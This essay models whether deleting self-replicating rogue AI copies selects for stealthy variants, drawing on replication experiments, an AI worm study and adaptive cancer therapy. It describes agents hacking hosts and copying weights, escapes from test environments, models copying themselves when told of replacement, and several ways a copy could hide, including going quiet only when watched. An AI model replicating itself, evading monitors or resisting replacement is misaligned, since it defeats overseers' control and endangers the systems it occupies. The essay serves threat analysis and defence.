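# The cost of evasion in self-replicating rogue AI, and whether takedowns select for it

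## Rogue AI copies, takedowns and the comparison with cancer treatment

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of the people who built or deployed it. Some researchers worry in particular about rogue AI that copies itself onto another computer and starts a second instance there, which then does the same. Defenders (security teams, hosting companies, police) would search for the copies and delete the ones they found. The copies that are hard to find would be left, so deletion could in principle make the population stealthier. But hiding probably also puts a copy at a disadvantage, so copies that hide may lose out to copies that don't. Researchers have published very little on how these two effects balance, and most of the evidence comes from models and from analogies with cancer, microbes and ordinary malware.

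Suppose two versions of a rogue AI are loose. Version A copies itself as fast as it can without hiding. Version B limits its activity so that defenders seldom notice it, which slows its copying. For illustration, say A's numbers grow by 20% a day and B's by 15%. If nobody interferes, A pulls ahead, and if the supply of computers is limited, A ends up running on most of them. If a defender deletes 10% of A's copies each day but only 1% of B's, A grows by 10% a day and B by 14%, so B pulls ahead. If the defender deleted only 3% of A's copies and 0.3% of B's, A would still grow faster, at 17% a day against 14.7%. The advantage shifts from A to B somewhere between those two levels of effort.

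A *replicator* is an AI system that makes working copies of itself, which can also copy themselves. A *variant* is a version of a replicator that differs from others in a trait its copies inherit. In a *takedown*, defenders detect a copy and remove it, and the takedown rate is the share of detectable copies they remove per day. Version A, the *detectable variant*, makes no effort to hide, and defenders remove it at the full takedown rate. Version B, the *evasive variant*, has an inherited trait that makes defenders less likely to find it. Its *evasion cost* is the fraction by which hiding lowers its copying rate, which is one quarter in the example.

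### What AI systems have done so far

Replicators in this sense exist in the laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports the clearest demonstration. The researchers work with Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In each run, they gave an AI agent on one machine the address of a second machine to attack. The second machine ran a web application in which they had planted a single, fairly easy security flaw. It had none of the defences a company would normally have, such as intrusion detection, and it kept login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt told the agent to break in, take the login details, and install a complete copy of a model on the target, together with its harness (the software that lets a model run commands). A run counted as a success if the new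 copy answered requests.

The agents often refused to take part, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count as failures. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline figures.

| Model running the attack | What it copied | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen's weights | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen's weights | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
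| Qwen3.6-27B | its own weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own weights | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own weights | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of the Qwen models. Claude and GPT run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so in those runs the agent installed a copy of Qwen. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how well a strong model can install another model's weights on an easy target. Only the Qwen runs show self-replication in the strict sense. Success rates on the task still rose steeply, from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

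A replicator's copies must also be able to copy themselves, and Air and colleagues tested this separately. When they used a finished copy of Qwen3.5-122B to attack a new target, it succeeded in 9% of runs, and the next generation succeeded in 6%, again not counting refusals. In another test, they started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread without further human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw at each step. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the test.

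All of this measures what the models can do when told to, not whether they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the success rates it measured on replication tasks had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Other experiments have elicited copying behaviour, but usually in situations designed to provoke it, such as telling the model that it will soon be replaced.

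The Palisade experiment also had nobody removing copies, so it doesn't directly measure the cost of evasion. It does suggest that a replicator that doesn't try to hide would be quite conspicuous. Copying the larger Qwen model meant moving about 119 gigabytes, and a new copy shows up as heavy use of the graphics processors (GPUs) it runs on. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts doubted that such copying poses an immediate threat, partly because hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues are less reassured, partly because large transfers and busy GPUs are routine wherever people do machine learning.

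Air and colleagues also note that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report they cite. If the chance of detection were the same every day, a ten-day median would mean that defenders found about 7% of copies per day, which gives a rough idea of what the takedown rate might be before they make any special effort. A population that doubled every hour would double 240 times in ten days, but the copies would run short of machines long before then. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in the wild to be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, that an attacker can reach, and that current models can break into. A shortage like this could make copies compete with one another.

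Outside the laboratory, the incidents of 2026 have been alarming but different in kind. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also reached at least twelve more websites and used them as message boards, though a message on a website is not a running copy of an agent. Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported that some researchers object to the phrase "rogue AI" for these incidents because the agents were still working toward goals that people had set. It also reported a warning from Dario Amodei,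 the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes between AI agents breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of the environments meant to hold them, and escaping fully, so that they go on running beyond anyone's control. The first two have already happened, but full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October. Even a full escape would fall short of a self-sustaining population, which has to make new copies at least as fast as it loses old ones. As of early December 2026, no public report seems to describe such a population. This is decent evidence against a large population of detectable replicators, but weaker evidence against a small population of evasive ones, which people would be least likely to report.

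Some of the missing pieces may arrive soon. In June, Mogensen (2026) described a prototype computer worm that uses AI to learn as it spreads, in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Anthropic warned in October that self-replicating AI is close, though Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems.

### Competitive release in tumours

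Cancer doctors already deal with a version of the A-and-B problem. The cells in a tumour differ from one another, and before treatment most may be sensitive to a given drug and a few resistant. One common explanation for why resistant cells are few is that resistance uses energy or slows growth, so sensitive cells outgrow them when there is no drug. Both kinds of cell need the same space and blood supply.

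The standard approach is to keep giving the highest dose the patient can tolerate. This kills many of the sensitive cells, and the tumour shrinks. The resistant cells survive and now have the space and blood supply to themselves. Eventually the tumour grows back, made up mostly of cells that the drug can't kill. This is called *competitive release*, in which a resistant or hidden type grows because removing its competitors has freed resources. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial*, a 2022 paper on prostate cancer, says continuous maximum dosing "maximally selects for resistance and rarely leads to cure".

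In adaptive therapy, doctors try to exploit the competition between drug-sensitive and resistant cells. The doctor gives the drug until the tumour has shrunk by some amount, then stops while plenty of sensitive cells are still alive. Without the drug, the sensitive cells grow faster than the resistant ones and keep crowding them. When the tumour is back at its old size, the doctor starts the drug again, and it should still work because most of the cells are still sensitive. The patient lives with a larger tumour than necessary in the short run, but the drug keeps working for longer. This makes sense only for cancers that doctors can't cure by killing every cell.

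In *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (2017), Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues worked out such a schedule for abiraterone, a drug that stops the body from making testosterone, which many prostate tumours depend on. They modelled three competing types of cell: those that need testosterone from elsewhere, those that make their own, and those that can do without it. In simulations of standard dosing, the third type took over. In the pilot trial, 17 men stopped taking abiraterone whenever their blood level of PSA, a protein that doctors use to track prostate tumours, fell below half its pre-treatment level, and started again when it returned to the pre-treatment level. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (2022) reports that their cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress and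 they survived for a median of 58.5 months, against 14.3 and 31.3 months for 16 men on the standard schedule. Those 16 men had chosen standard dosing rather than being randomly assigned to it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected how long they lived.

The differences between the groups are large, but the trial had only 33 patients. The adaptive group spent 46% of the trial off the drug. Four of its members were still cycling on and off it without progression after 53 to 70 months, by which time the disease had progressed in every man in the comparison group. In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) answered three objections to how they had analysed and reported the earlier results.

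For the AI question, the most relevant number in the 2022 paper may be a ratio comparing how strongly the sensitive and resistant cells suppress each other. The researchers estimated it by fitting their model to the patients' data, and it was two to three times higher than they had assumed before the trial. In the usual notation, that means the sensitive cells suppress the resistant ones considerably more than the resistant ones suppress them. Adaptive therapy depends on this suppression, because keeping the sensitive cells alive would achieve nothing if they barely held the resistant ones back.

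In this comparison, sensitive cells correspond to detectable copies, resistant cells to evasive ones, and the drug to takedown. The survival figures are measurements, the strength of competition is an estimate from a model, and the step from tumours to software is only an analogy. The analogy has at least one obvious weakness. A doctor can usually tell that a resistant prostate tumour is growing again, even if the drug has stopped working, because most resistant cells raise PSA or appear on scans. Evasive copies are by definition the ones that defenders tend to miss, so a defender who counted only the copies found could see that count fall while the total rose.

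### Two claims and four premises

One argument is that copies that evade better will replace the rest. Defenders delete the copies they can see, the hidden ones survive and multiply, and after enough rounds only hidden ones remain. This matters to anyone who, like Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, counts autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities of AI. The essay *Darwin’s LLMs* states the general principle: "Traits that increase their own transmission outcompete those that don’t." It lists stealth first among the traits that natural selection might favour in escaped AI systems.

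The opposing claim is that stealth is a handicap, because it means using fewer resources and copying more slowly. The same essay suggests that escaped AIs "might limit their own consumption of resources and replicate slowly" to avoid setting off an investigation, though it does not describe this as a handicap. But a copy that replicates slowly leaves fewer descendants, so by the principle just quoted it should lose to a faster one whenever nobody is looking for either.

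Both claims can be true of the same two variants. With the invented numbers for A and B, the first claim holds when the defender deletes 10 in 100 visible copies a day, and the second holds when the defender deletes 3. To conclude that detectable copies could keep evasive ones in check, and that heavy takedown would undo this, one needs four premises:

1. Variants differ in how well they hide, and their copies inherit the difference.
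2. Hiding costs something in compute, speed or opportunity.
3. The variants compete for a limited resource, so that each copy of one leaves less room for the other.
4. Takedown falls mainly on the detectable copies.

Inheritance is one of the standard conditions for natural selection, which *Darwin's LLMs* takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce faster than others. If copies did not inherit their parents' ability to hide, takedowns would shrink the population without making it stealthier. The Palisade experiment shows why inheritance can't be assumed. In the run across three continents, every copy received the same weights and prompt. Across the experiments generally, though, each agent improvised the details of installation, so they differed from copy to copy. An improvised detail that happened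 to make a copy harder to spot would not necessarily pass to that copy's own copies. People also disagree about whether AI systems evolve in Darwin's sense at all.

Detectable copies have an advantage only because hiding slows replication. If it didn't, A and B would copy themselves equally fast, and even a very light takedown effort that missed B would put B ahead.

If a defender deletes half of the A copies and none of the B copies, B's share of the population rises whether or not the two compete, so it is easy to mistake B's mere survival for competition. B's numbers rise as a result only if the deleted copies were using something that B needs and can now take. If A and B ran on entirely different kinds of machine, deleting A would not increase B's numbers, and competition would be no reason to hesitate over deleting A. The argument for leaving some sensitive cells alive in a tumour depends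 on the number of resistant cells rather than their share, and any similar argument about AI copies would also depend on numbers.

The premise about takedown isn't trivial, because defenders can't delete copies they haven't found but can still act against them in other ways. Every copy in the Palisade experiment got onto its machine through a security flaw, and a defender who repairs such a flaw shuts out both A and B without needing to know that either exists.

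## When an evasive variant spreads: cost, takedown and crowding

In the opening example, the evasive version, B, grows 5 percentage points a day more slowly than version A but avoids nine-tenths of the takedowns. B therefore does better than A once the takedown rate exceeds about 5.6% a day, the point at which nine-tenths of the rate equals 5 points. This calculation assumes that both versions always have free machines to copy themselves onto. When machines run short, B can do better than A at a much lower takedown rate, because A's faster copying is of little use without machines for the copies.

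A model with two variants and a fixed number of machines shows how much lower. It is an illustration adapted from published models of tumours under treatment. Nobody has fitted it to real replicators, and all its replicator numbers are invented.

### Two variants on a limited number of hosts

Let K be the number of usable hosts, meaning machines that a replicator can reach, get into and run on, with room for one copy each. N copies are running. Some belong to the detectable variant D and the rest to the evasive variant E. The free share of hosts is then 1 − N/K, and the two variants grow, per copy per day, at these rates:

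D: r(1 − N/K) − m − δ

E: r(1 − c)(1 − N/K) − m − (1 − e)δ

The copying rate, r, is the number of new copies that a detectable copy makes per day when every host is free. As hosts fill up, more copying attempts fail, so r is multiplied by the share of hosts that are still free. Turnover, m, is the daily rate at which copies disappear for reasons other than takedown, such as device resets or expired accounts. The takedown rate is δ and the evasion cost is c. The *evasion benefit*, e, is the fraction by which hiding lowers the takedown rate.

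These are continuous rates, so they can exceed 1. At low values, the takedown rate nearly equals the share of detectable copies removed each day. At 0.5 per day, defenders remove about 39% of detectable copies in a day, and at 1 per day, the average detectable copy lasts one day before they take it down.

*Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* (Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) describes drug-sensitive and resistant cells with almost the same pair of equations as the two-variant model. Both kinds of cell compete for space and die at the same background rate, and the resistant ones may divide more slowly. But the drug kills sensitive cells only while they are dividing, whereas takedown can remove a copy at any time. The resistant cells are also completely resistant, while defenders still find some of the evasive copies.

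### The break-even takedown rate

Subtracting D's growth rate from E's leaves

eδ − cr(1 − N/K).

The term eδ is the loss to takedown that E avoids by hiding, and cr(1 − N/K) is the copying that E gives up. E's share of the population rises whenever eδ is larger. Crowding favours hiding because neither variant can copy much when hosts are scarce, so E gives up less copying but still avoids the same loss to takedown.

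When the replicators have just begun to spread, nearly all hosts are free, and E gains on D if δ is greater than cr/e.

In a crowded population of detectable copies, D has spread until its copying only just makes up for its losses, so r(1 − N/K) equals m + δ. Putting this into the comparison gives eδ > c(m + δ), which rearranges to the *break-even takedown rate*:

δ* = cm / (e − c)

Above this rate, a few evasive copies can spread through the population and displace D. The threshold doesn't depend on the copying rate r. The formula applies only if e is greater than c. Otherwise, the cost of evasion is too high for the variant to displace D in a crowded population at any takedown rate.

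Suppose r is 0.35 per day, so that detectable copies double in two days when they have unlimited room and no losses. Turnover is 0.05 per day, so a copy that nobody takes down lasts 20 days on average. Hiding slows copying by a fifth (c = 0.2) and prevents four-fifths of takedowns (e = 0.8). The break-even takedown rate is then about 0.017 per day in a crowded population and 0.0875 per day in an expanding one, about five times as high.

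The ten-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite would correspond to a takedown rate of about 0.07 per day, which falls between the two. At that rate, D's share of the copies would grow early in the expansion. Once copies occupied more than a fifth of the hosts, E's share would grow instead, and E would eventually take over. So an early sample of almost entirely detectable copies wouldn't show that hiding loses in the long run.

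Eliminating either variant requires a much higher takedown rate. D dies out if δ is above 0.30 per day. E, which faces only a fifth of the takedown rate, dies out only if δ is above 1.15. Between those values, only E survives. At 0.5 per day, it settles at about 46% of hosts.

In the long run, no evasive copies remain if the takedown rate is below break-even. Just above break-even, they occupy about 81% of hosts, and their number falls as takedown gets heavier. Heavier takedown always reduces the total number of copies in the long run, even when it makes the population stealthier.

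The transition could still be misleading. Suppose D has filled the hosts available to it, E makes up 1% of the copies, and defenders begin takedowns at 0.5 per day. After about two weeks, the two variants together occupy less than 5% of hosts, which would look like a success, but E makes up half of the remaining copies. Over the next month or two, E grows to nearly 46% of hosts through competitive release.

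The thresholds depend heavily on the evasion cost, as the table shows. Everything else is as in the example.

| Evasion cost (c) | E displaces D in a crowded population above | E outgrows D in an expanding population above | E dies out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0033 per day | 0.022 per day | 1.41 per day |
| 0.2 | 0.017 per day | 0.088 per day | 1.15 per day |
| 0.5 | 0.083 per day | 0.22 per day | 0.63 per day |

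If hiding costs nothing, δ* is zero, and any takedown effort eventually favours E. A positive cost raises the threshold above zero, but often not by much, so hidden copies can still win when hiding is costly. With a cost of 5%, E wins in a crowded population even if the average detectable copy runs for 300 days before defenders take it down. With a cost of 50%, E still wins if that time is shorter than 12 days.

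### Turnover determines how much a cost matters

The break-even rate is proportional to turnover, m. If m were zero, the break-even rate would be zero however much evasion slowed copying, because no host in a full population would ever come free and slower copying would be no disadvantage. With no takedowns, a small group of evasive copies among many detectable ones shrinks at a rate of cm, or 1% a day in the example.

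Strobl, West and colleagues found the same effect in tumours in their 2021 paper *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*. According to the Oxford Mathematical Institute, where Strobl was a doctoral student, they used a simple model to compare continuous treatment with adaptive therapy on the schedule from the prostate cancer trial. Adaptive therapy did better under a wide range of conditions. To the researchers' surprise, making resistance costly slowed the disease but didn't change the relative benefit of adaptive therapy. Then they added cell death to the model. If cells rarely die, slow-growing resistant cells can survive until the next round of treatment. If cells die quickly, each has fewer chances to divide, so any delay in dividing matters more.

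They also fitted the model to data from prostate cancer patients. Patients whose cancer progressed had lower estimated resistance costs than patients with similar estimated turnover whose cancer did not progress. This is consistent with the theory, but the costs and turnover are model estimates, not measurements from the tumours.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much turnover matters. *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*, a simulation study that builds on the same line of work, compared low and high turnover while keeping the cells' doubling times the same. The cost of resistance then seemed to matter more than turnover. Cost also has the larger effect in the two-variant model, though only for these numbers. Doubling turnover doubles the break-even rate, while doubling the cost from 0.2 to 0.4 triples it.

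Turnover also limits how fast a population can become detectable again. Suppose E has taken over, D is down to 1% of the copies, and defenders stop all takedowns. D now has the advantage, but it can expand only as hosts become free, so it needs about 380 days to return to half of the population, or more than five years if turnover is 0.01 per day. E took two weeks to rise from 1% to half under heavy takedown. In the cancer trial, pausing treatment helped because the sensitive cells grew back during the pause. A pause in takedowns might have to last much longer to help, and the number of copies would be rising in the meantime.

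### Competition can matter without a cost

Early work on adaptive therapy generally assumed that resistance is costly. The review *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* reports mixed answers on whether the therapy needs this to be true. *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment* (Viossat and Noble, 2021) makes the clearest argument that it doesn't. *Containment* means holding a population at a tolerable size instead of trying to eliminate it.

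They compared two idealised treatments. One kills every sensitive cell immediately. The other, containment, kills just enough of them to keep the tumour at its original size for as long as any are left. They proved that containment maximises the time until the tumour grows past its original size, and that killing all the sensitive cells at the start is the worst of the treatments that eventually eliminate them.

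The intuition is that the more sensitive cells there are, the longer the resistant population takes to grow by a given small amount. Containment keeps as many sensitive cells as the size limit allows throughout, so each increase takes as long as possible. This holds even if resistant cells grow faster than sensitive ones.

The proof requires that extra sensitive cells never speed up the growth of resistant cells, and containment gains something only if they slow it down. It also assumes that the drug has no effect on resistant cells, and it ignores new mutations after treatment starts. The original argument mostly assumed that a larger resistant population doesn't help sensitive cells. This fails for drugs that kill only dividing cells, because crowding by resistant cells stops sensitive cells from dividing and so protects them. Alvarez and Viossat (2022) showed in *Tumor containment for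 Norton-Simon models* that the main results still hold when this assumption is relaxed, even with some mutation from sensitive to resistant cells.

In one of Viossat and Noble's simulations, the tumour started with 10 billion cells, including 230,000 resistant cells whose resistance did not slow their growth. The tumour outgrew its original size after 186 days if all the sensitive cells died at once, and after 340 days under ideal containment. The ratio of the second time to the first is x / ln(1 + x), where x is ln(N₀/R₀) / ln(K/N₀), N₀ is the initial number of cells, R₀ is the initial number of resistant cells, and K is the largest size the tumour could reach. Here x is about 2, so the ratio is about 1.8. The ratio is larger when resistant cells are rarer or the tumour is closer to its maximum size.

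The same thing happens in the two-variant model. If evasion has no cost, E eventually outcompetes D, but competition from D can slow its spread a lot. At a takedown rate of 0.07 per day, a few costless evasive copies among many detectable ones double about every 12 days. Without the detectable copies, they would double every 2.4 days.

So competition can matter even when evasion has no cost. Nor does a cost guarantee that competition matters, because a slow-copying evasive variant that never runs short of hosts doesn't benefit when detectable copies are removed. A cost does make it possible to keep E out for good. In the example, this requires a takedown rate below 0.017 per day, which leaves detectable copies on at least 81% of usable hosts.

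How much competition slows the evasive variant depends on how growth slows as the population gets bigger. Viossat and Noble's tumour was at only 0.5% of its maximum size, but competition was already strong because they used the Gompertz growth law, under which growth slows considerably even in small tumours. The two-variant model uses logistic growth, where the copying rate falls in proportion to the share of hosts in use. Under logistic growth with the same maximum size, competition in a tumour that small would slow the resistant cells by about 0.5%. Viossat and Noble expect containment to help less under logistic growth, and possibly much less.

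It also matters whether the cost depends on competition. In their model, halving the growth rate of resistant cells doubles the time to progression under both ideal containment and immediate elimination, so containment's relative advantage does not change. That advantage does increase if the cost harms resistant cells mainly when sensitive cells are around. By analogy, an evasive copy might be slow everywhere, or only where detectable copies are taking the machines it needs. Detectable copies would be more useful as competitors in the second case.

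### Assumptions that could change the result

The two-variant model starts with both variants present and ignores the supply of new ones. It also treats the evasion benefit e as fixed, which is probably wrong, because defenders who discover a few evasive copies may learn how to find the rest. If this lowered e from 0.8 to 0.4, the crowded break-even rate would triple, from 0.017 to 0.05 per day. If e fell to 0.2, the same as the cost, E could no longer displace D. Better hiding has much less effect on the break-even rate. Perfect concealment (e = 1) would lower it only to 0.0125 per day, although takedown could then never eliminate E.

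If defenders learn mainly from the copies they find, e might fall as E becomes more common, and the two variants could then coexist. At a takedown rate of 0.07, E would spread until defenders had reduced its evasion benefit to about 0.34, at which point neither variant would have an advantage. Viossat and Noble warn that the logic of containment changes when resistance is only partial, because treatment can then attack resistant cells directly. In that case, it may be better to switch to the maximum dose before containment fails. An evasive variant that defenders still find a fifth as often as a detectable one is more like a partially resistant cell than a fully resistant one.

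Defenders may also be most likely to notice a copy while it is copying itself, since that can involve moving a hundred gigabytes or more. This would be closer to the tumour model of Strobl and colleagues, where the drug kills only dividing cells. Suppose that whenever defenders catch a copying attempt, the new copy fails and they also remove the parent. With c = 0.2 and e = 0.8 as before, E would do better than D if defenders caught more than about 12% of D's attempts. Crowding and turnover would not change this threshold, because takedown and the evasion cost would both act only on copying. How much turnover matters therefore depends on whether defenders can find copies that are not copying themselves.

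The model also assumes that D and E compete for the same hosts and that hosts are scarce enough for this to matter. In *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive therapy in mice whose tumours mostly showed no sign of crowding. They expected it to do best, but mice on it survived for an average of 127 days, against 221 days for continuous treatment and 52 for no treatment. In four of the five untreated mice, exponential growth described the tumour better than growth that levels off. In the researchers' models of the trial, resistance carried a cost, but resistant and sensitive cells didn't compete. Resistance also rose faster during treatment than it fell during pauses.

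Each group had only five mice, the mice had weakened immune systems, and the models didn't reproduce the ups and downs of the tumours under adaptive therapy. The result is still a serious reason not to assume competition. Results may differ in patients with the same broad type of cancer. *Can evolutionary therapy be applied in non-small cell lung cancer?* reports that the best-fitting model of patients on another drug, erlotinib, included both crowding and competition that depends on how common each type of cell is.

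Even when two types compete, growth measured separately may not predict the winner. *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* (Kane, Mestas and colleagues, 2025) found 47 experiments that grew resistant and sensitive cancer cells together without a drug. Resistant cells lost in 32 (68%) and won in 13 (28%), and neither type won in 2. In one prostate cancer line, radiotherapy-resistant cells grew faster than sensitive cells on their own but lost when the two were grown together. In a liver cancer study, resistant cells dominated mixed tumours, although tumours of resistant cells alone were smaller than tumours of sensitive cells alone.

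The two-variant model can't produce either result, because its variants affect each other only by taking up hosts. Interactions between types might also explain why doctors often find costly resistance before treatment begins. Maltas, Tadele and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-Dependent Ecological Interactions Increase the Prevalence, and Shape the Distribution*, argue that resistant cells can stay more numerous than their cost would suggest when interactions depend on how common each type is. If something similar happened among replicators, there would already be more copies of the evasive variant when takedowns began. Estimating c by timing isolated copies in a laboratory could also give the wrong answer about which variant would win in a mixed population.

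Finally, the model assumes perfect mixing, meaning that every copy is equally likely to compete with every other. Strobl and colleagues tested this assumption for tumours by simulating cells on a 100-by-100 grid, where each cell could divide only into an empty neighbouring square. Adaptive therapy still worked on average, even without a resistance cost or turnover. With 75% of the squares full and one cell in a thousand resistant, it delayed progression by about 15 months.

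But resistant cells formed colonies, so only the cells at a colony's edge competed with sensitive cells. Adaptive therapy helped less when the researchers started with two separate groups of resistant cells instead of one, because both groups had room to expand each time the drug cleared sensitive cells. The perfectly mixed version of the model usually predicted a larger benefit from adaptive therapy than the grid did. In some runs on the grid, continuous treatment controlled the tumour for longer, which can't happen in the mixed version. In *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, Rob Noble writes that formulas based on total numbers only approximate average behaviour, since the growth of real cells depends on their neighbours and on local resources.

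Replicators may mix better than tumour cells because they can move much farther and faster. In the Palisade experiment, copies moved between continents in under three hours. But machines that share a security flaw often belong to the same organisation, so a copy that gets into one of them may compete mostly with its own descendants. Taking down detectable copies elsewhere would then free few hosts that it could use.

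## What hiding would cost a running AI copy

The evasion cost c in the two-variant model was an invented number, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of it for a real AI replicator. To measure it directly, researchers would have to release the same replicator twice into the same isolated network, once with hiding and once without, and compare how fast it spread. They have only run the test without hiding. Any estimate of c therefore has to combine assumed figures for protected computation with results from experiments on slow hardware and small models, most of them run for other purposes.

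A copy could hide in four broad ways. It could do less, so that there is less to notice, run on poor hardware that nobody watches, disguise or encrypt its computation, or spread itself over many small machines. Each requires giving something up, but having less computing power doesn't necessarily mean having fewer copies.

### When a cost slows copying

Suppose a copy takes an average time T to make another copy, so that its copying rate is 1/T. If hiding adds a delay t each time, the rate falls to 1/(T + t), and the evasion cost is

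c = t / (T + t).

How much a delay slows replication depends on how long each copy already takes. In the Palisade experiment, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes when the researchers supplied the target's address. If a replicator could keep making one copy an hour, an extra 15 minutes per copy would reduce its replication rate by 20% (c = 0.2). In the example from the previous section, a detectable copy makes 0.35 copies a day, or about one every 69 hours, so the extra 15 minutes would reduce the rate by only 0.4%. If searching for suitable servers is the main bottleneck, as Air and colleagues expect, a delay during installation matters little.

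Other costs come with every unit of work, such as encryption that slows all computation. If computation takes up a share w of the time needed to make a copy, and hiding makes each computation take 1 + s times as long, then

c = ws / (1 + ws).

If hiding slows computation tenfold (s = 9), c is 0.9 when computation takes up all of the time needed to make a copy, and 0.47 when it takes up a tenth of that time.

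A one-off cost delays a variant but doesn't slow its later growth. Suppose the first evasive copy needs three days to work out how to hide, and its descendants inherit the method. With the example's numbers and plenty of available hosts, the detectable variant would grow about 2.5-fold in those three days. It would keep that lead but not extend it, because the evasive copies would then replicate just as fast. In the model, c would be zero, so even light takedown would let the evasive variant catch up. A one-off cost matters mainly if it is high enough to keep the variant from getting started.

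### The baseline: a worm that made no effort to hide

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built around an AI agent that works out a new attack for each target. The agent ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough for a single data-centre GPU. The researchers released the worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, Windows systems and small internet-connected devices. It ran for seven days without human help, and they repeated the experiment 15 times.

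On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and installed working copies on 20.4. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and up to 7.

Going from 1 copy to about 21 in a week means doubling every 1.6 days. Targets were running out by the end, so the worm probably spread faster at the start. If crowding slowed it as the two-variant model assumes, its copying rate with plenty of free hosts would be about 0.58 per day, or a doubling every 1.2 days. This is a rough calculation from the averages, and Guan and colleagues don't fit such a model. It suggests that the invented rate of 0.35 per day is the right order of magnitude for an easy network.

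The network was also easy to break into, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran active defences. In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Futurism quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly making a similar complaint about the Palisade tests. He thinks their results might look "far less scary" in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out hiding. They gave the worm no instructions or tools for covering its tracks or reducing its network use, and they held back improvements that would have made it stealthier unless they needed them to show that the threat was credible. The experiment therefore provides evidence about r but not c. This gap in the evidence is partly deliberate, and it may last because the researchers best placed to measure the cost of evasion have good reasons not to build the evasive AI they would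 need to study.

### Doing less

The simplest way for a copy to attract less attention is to do less. The value of c depends on which activity it cuts. If it cuts work unrelated to copying itself, c is zero. If it makes half as many attempts to copy itself, it will probably make about half as many new copies, so c is about 0.5.

The worm experiment gives some indirect support for that proportionality. Guan and colleagues found that a single agent's attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because its many copies kept returning to difficult targets until something worked. A worm that relies on repeated attempts should spread much less if it makes fewer of them. The loss would be smaller if the abandoned attempts were mostly hopeless, so an agent that judges targets better might give up some activity and lose little.

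Hiding may also reduce a replicator's income. If it rents its machines, working less means it can rent fewer of them. But the worm ran on stolen computing power, so an extra copy cost the attacker nothing. For a replicator like that, income hardly matters, and being quiet hurts it almost entirely by reducing the number of attempts it makes.

There is also a limit to how far a variant can slow its copying to stay hidden. In the example, 5% of copies disappear each day through turnover, so each copy must make an average of at least 0.05 new ones a day for the variant to survive. A variant that cut its copying rate from 0.35 to below 0.05, a reduction of about 86%, would die out even if hosts were plentiful and defenders never found a copy.

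All this assumes that the variant is quiet all the time. One that went quiet only when someone was watching would pay less.

### Living on poor hardware

Many cheap household devices have weak security and no one looking after them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether such devices could support a replicator. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices like smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

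That conclusion is based on several separate tests. In one, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to run a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They split the model across all 15 boxes, and it ran, but very slowly. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

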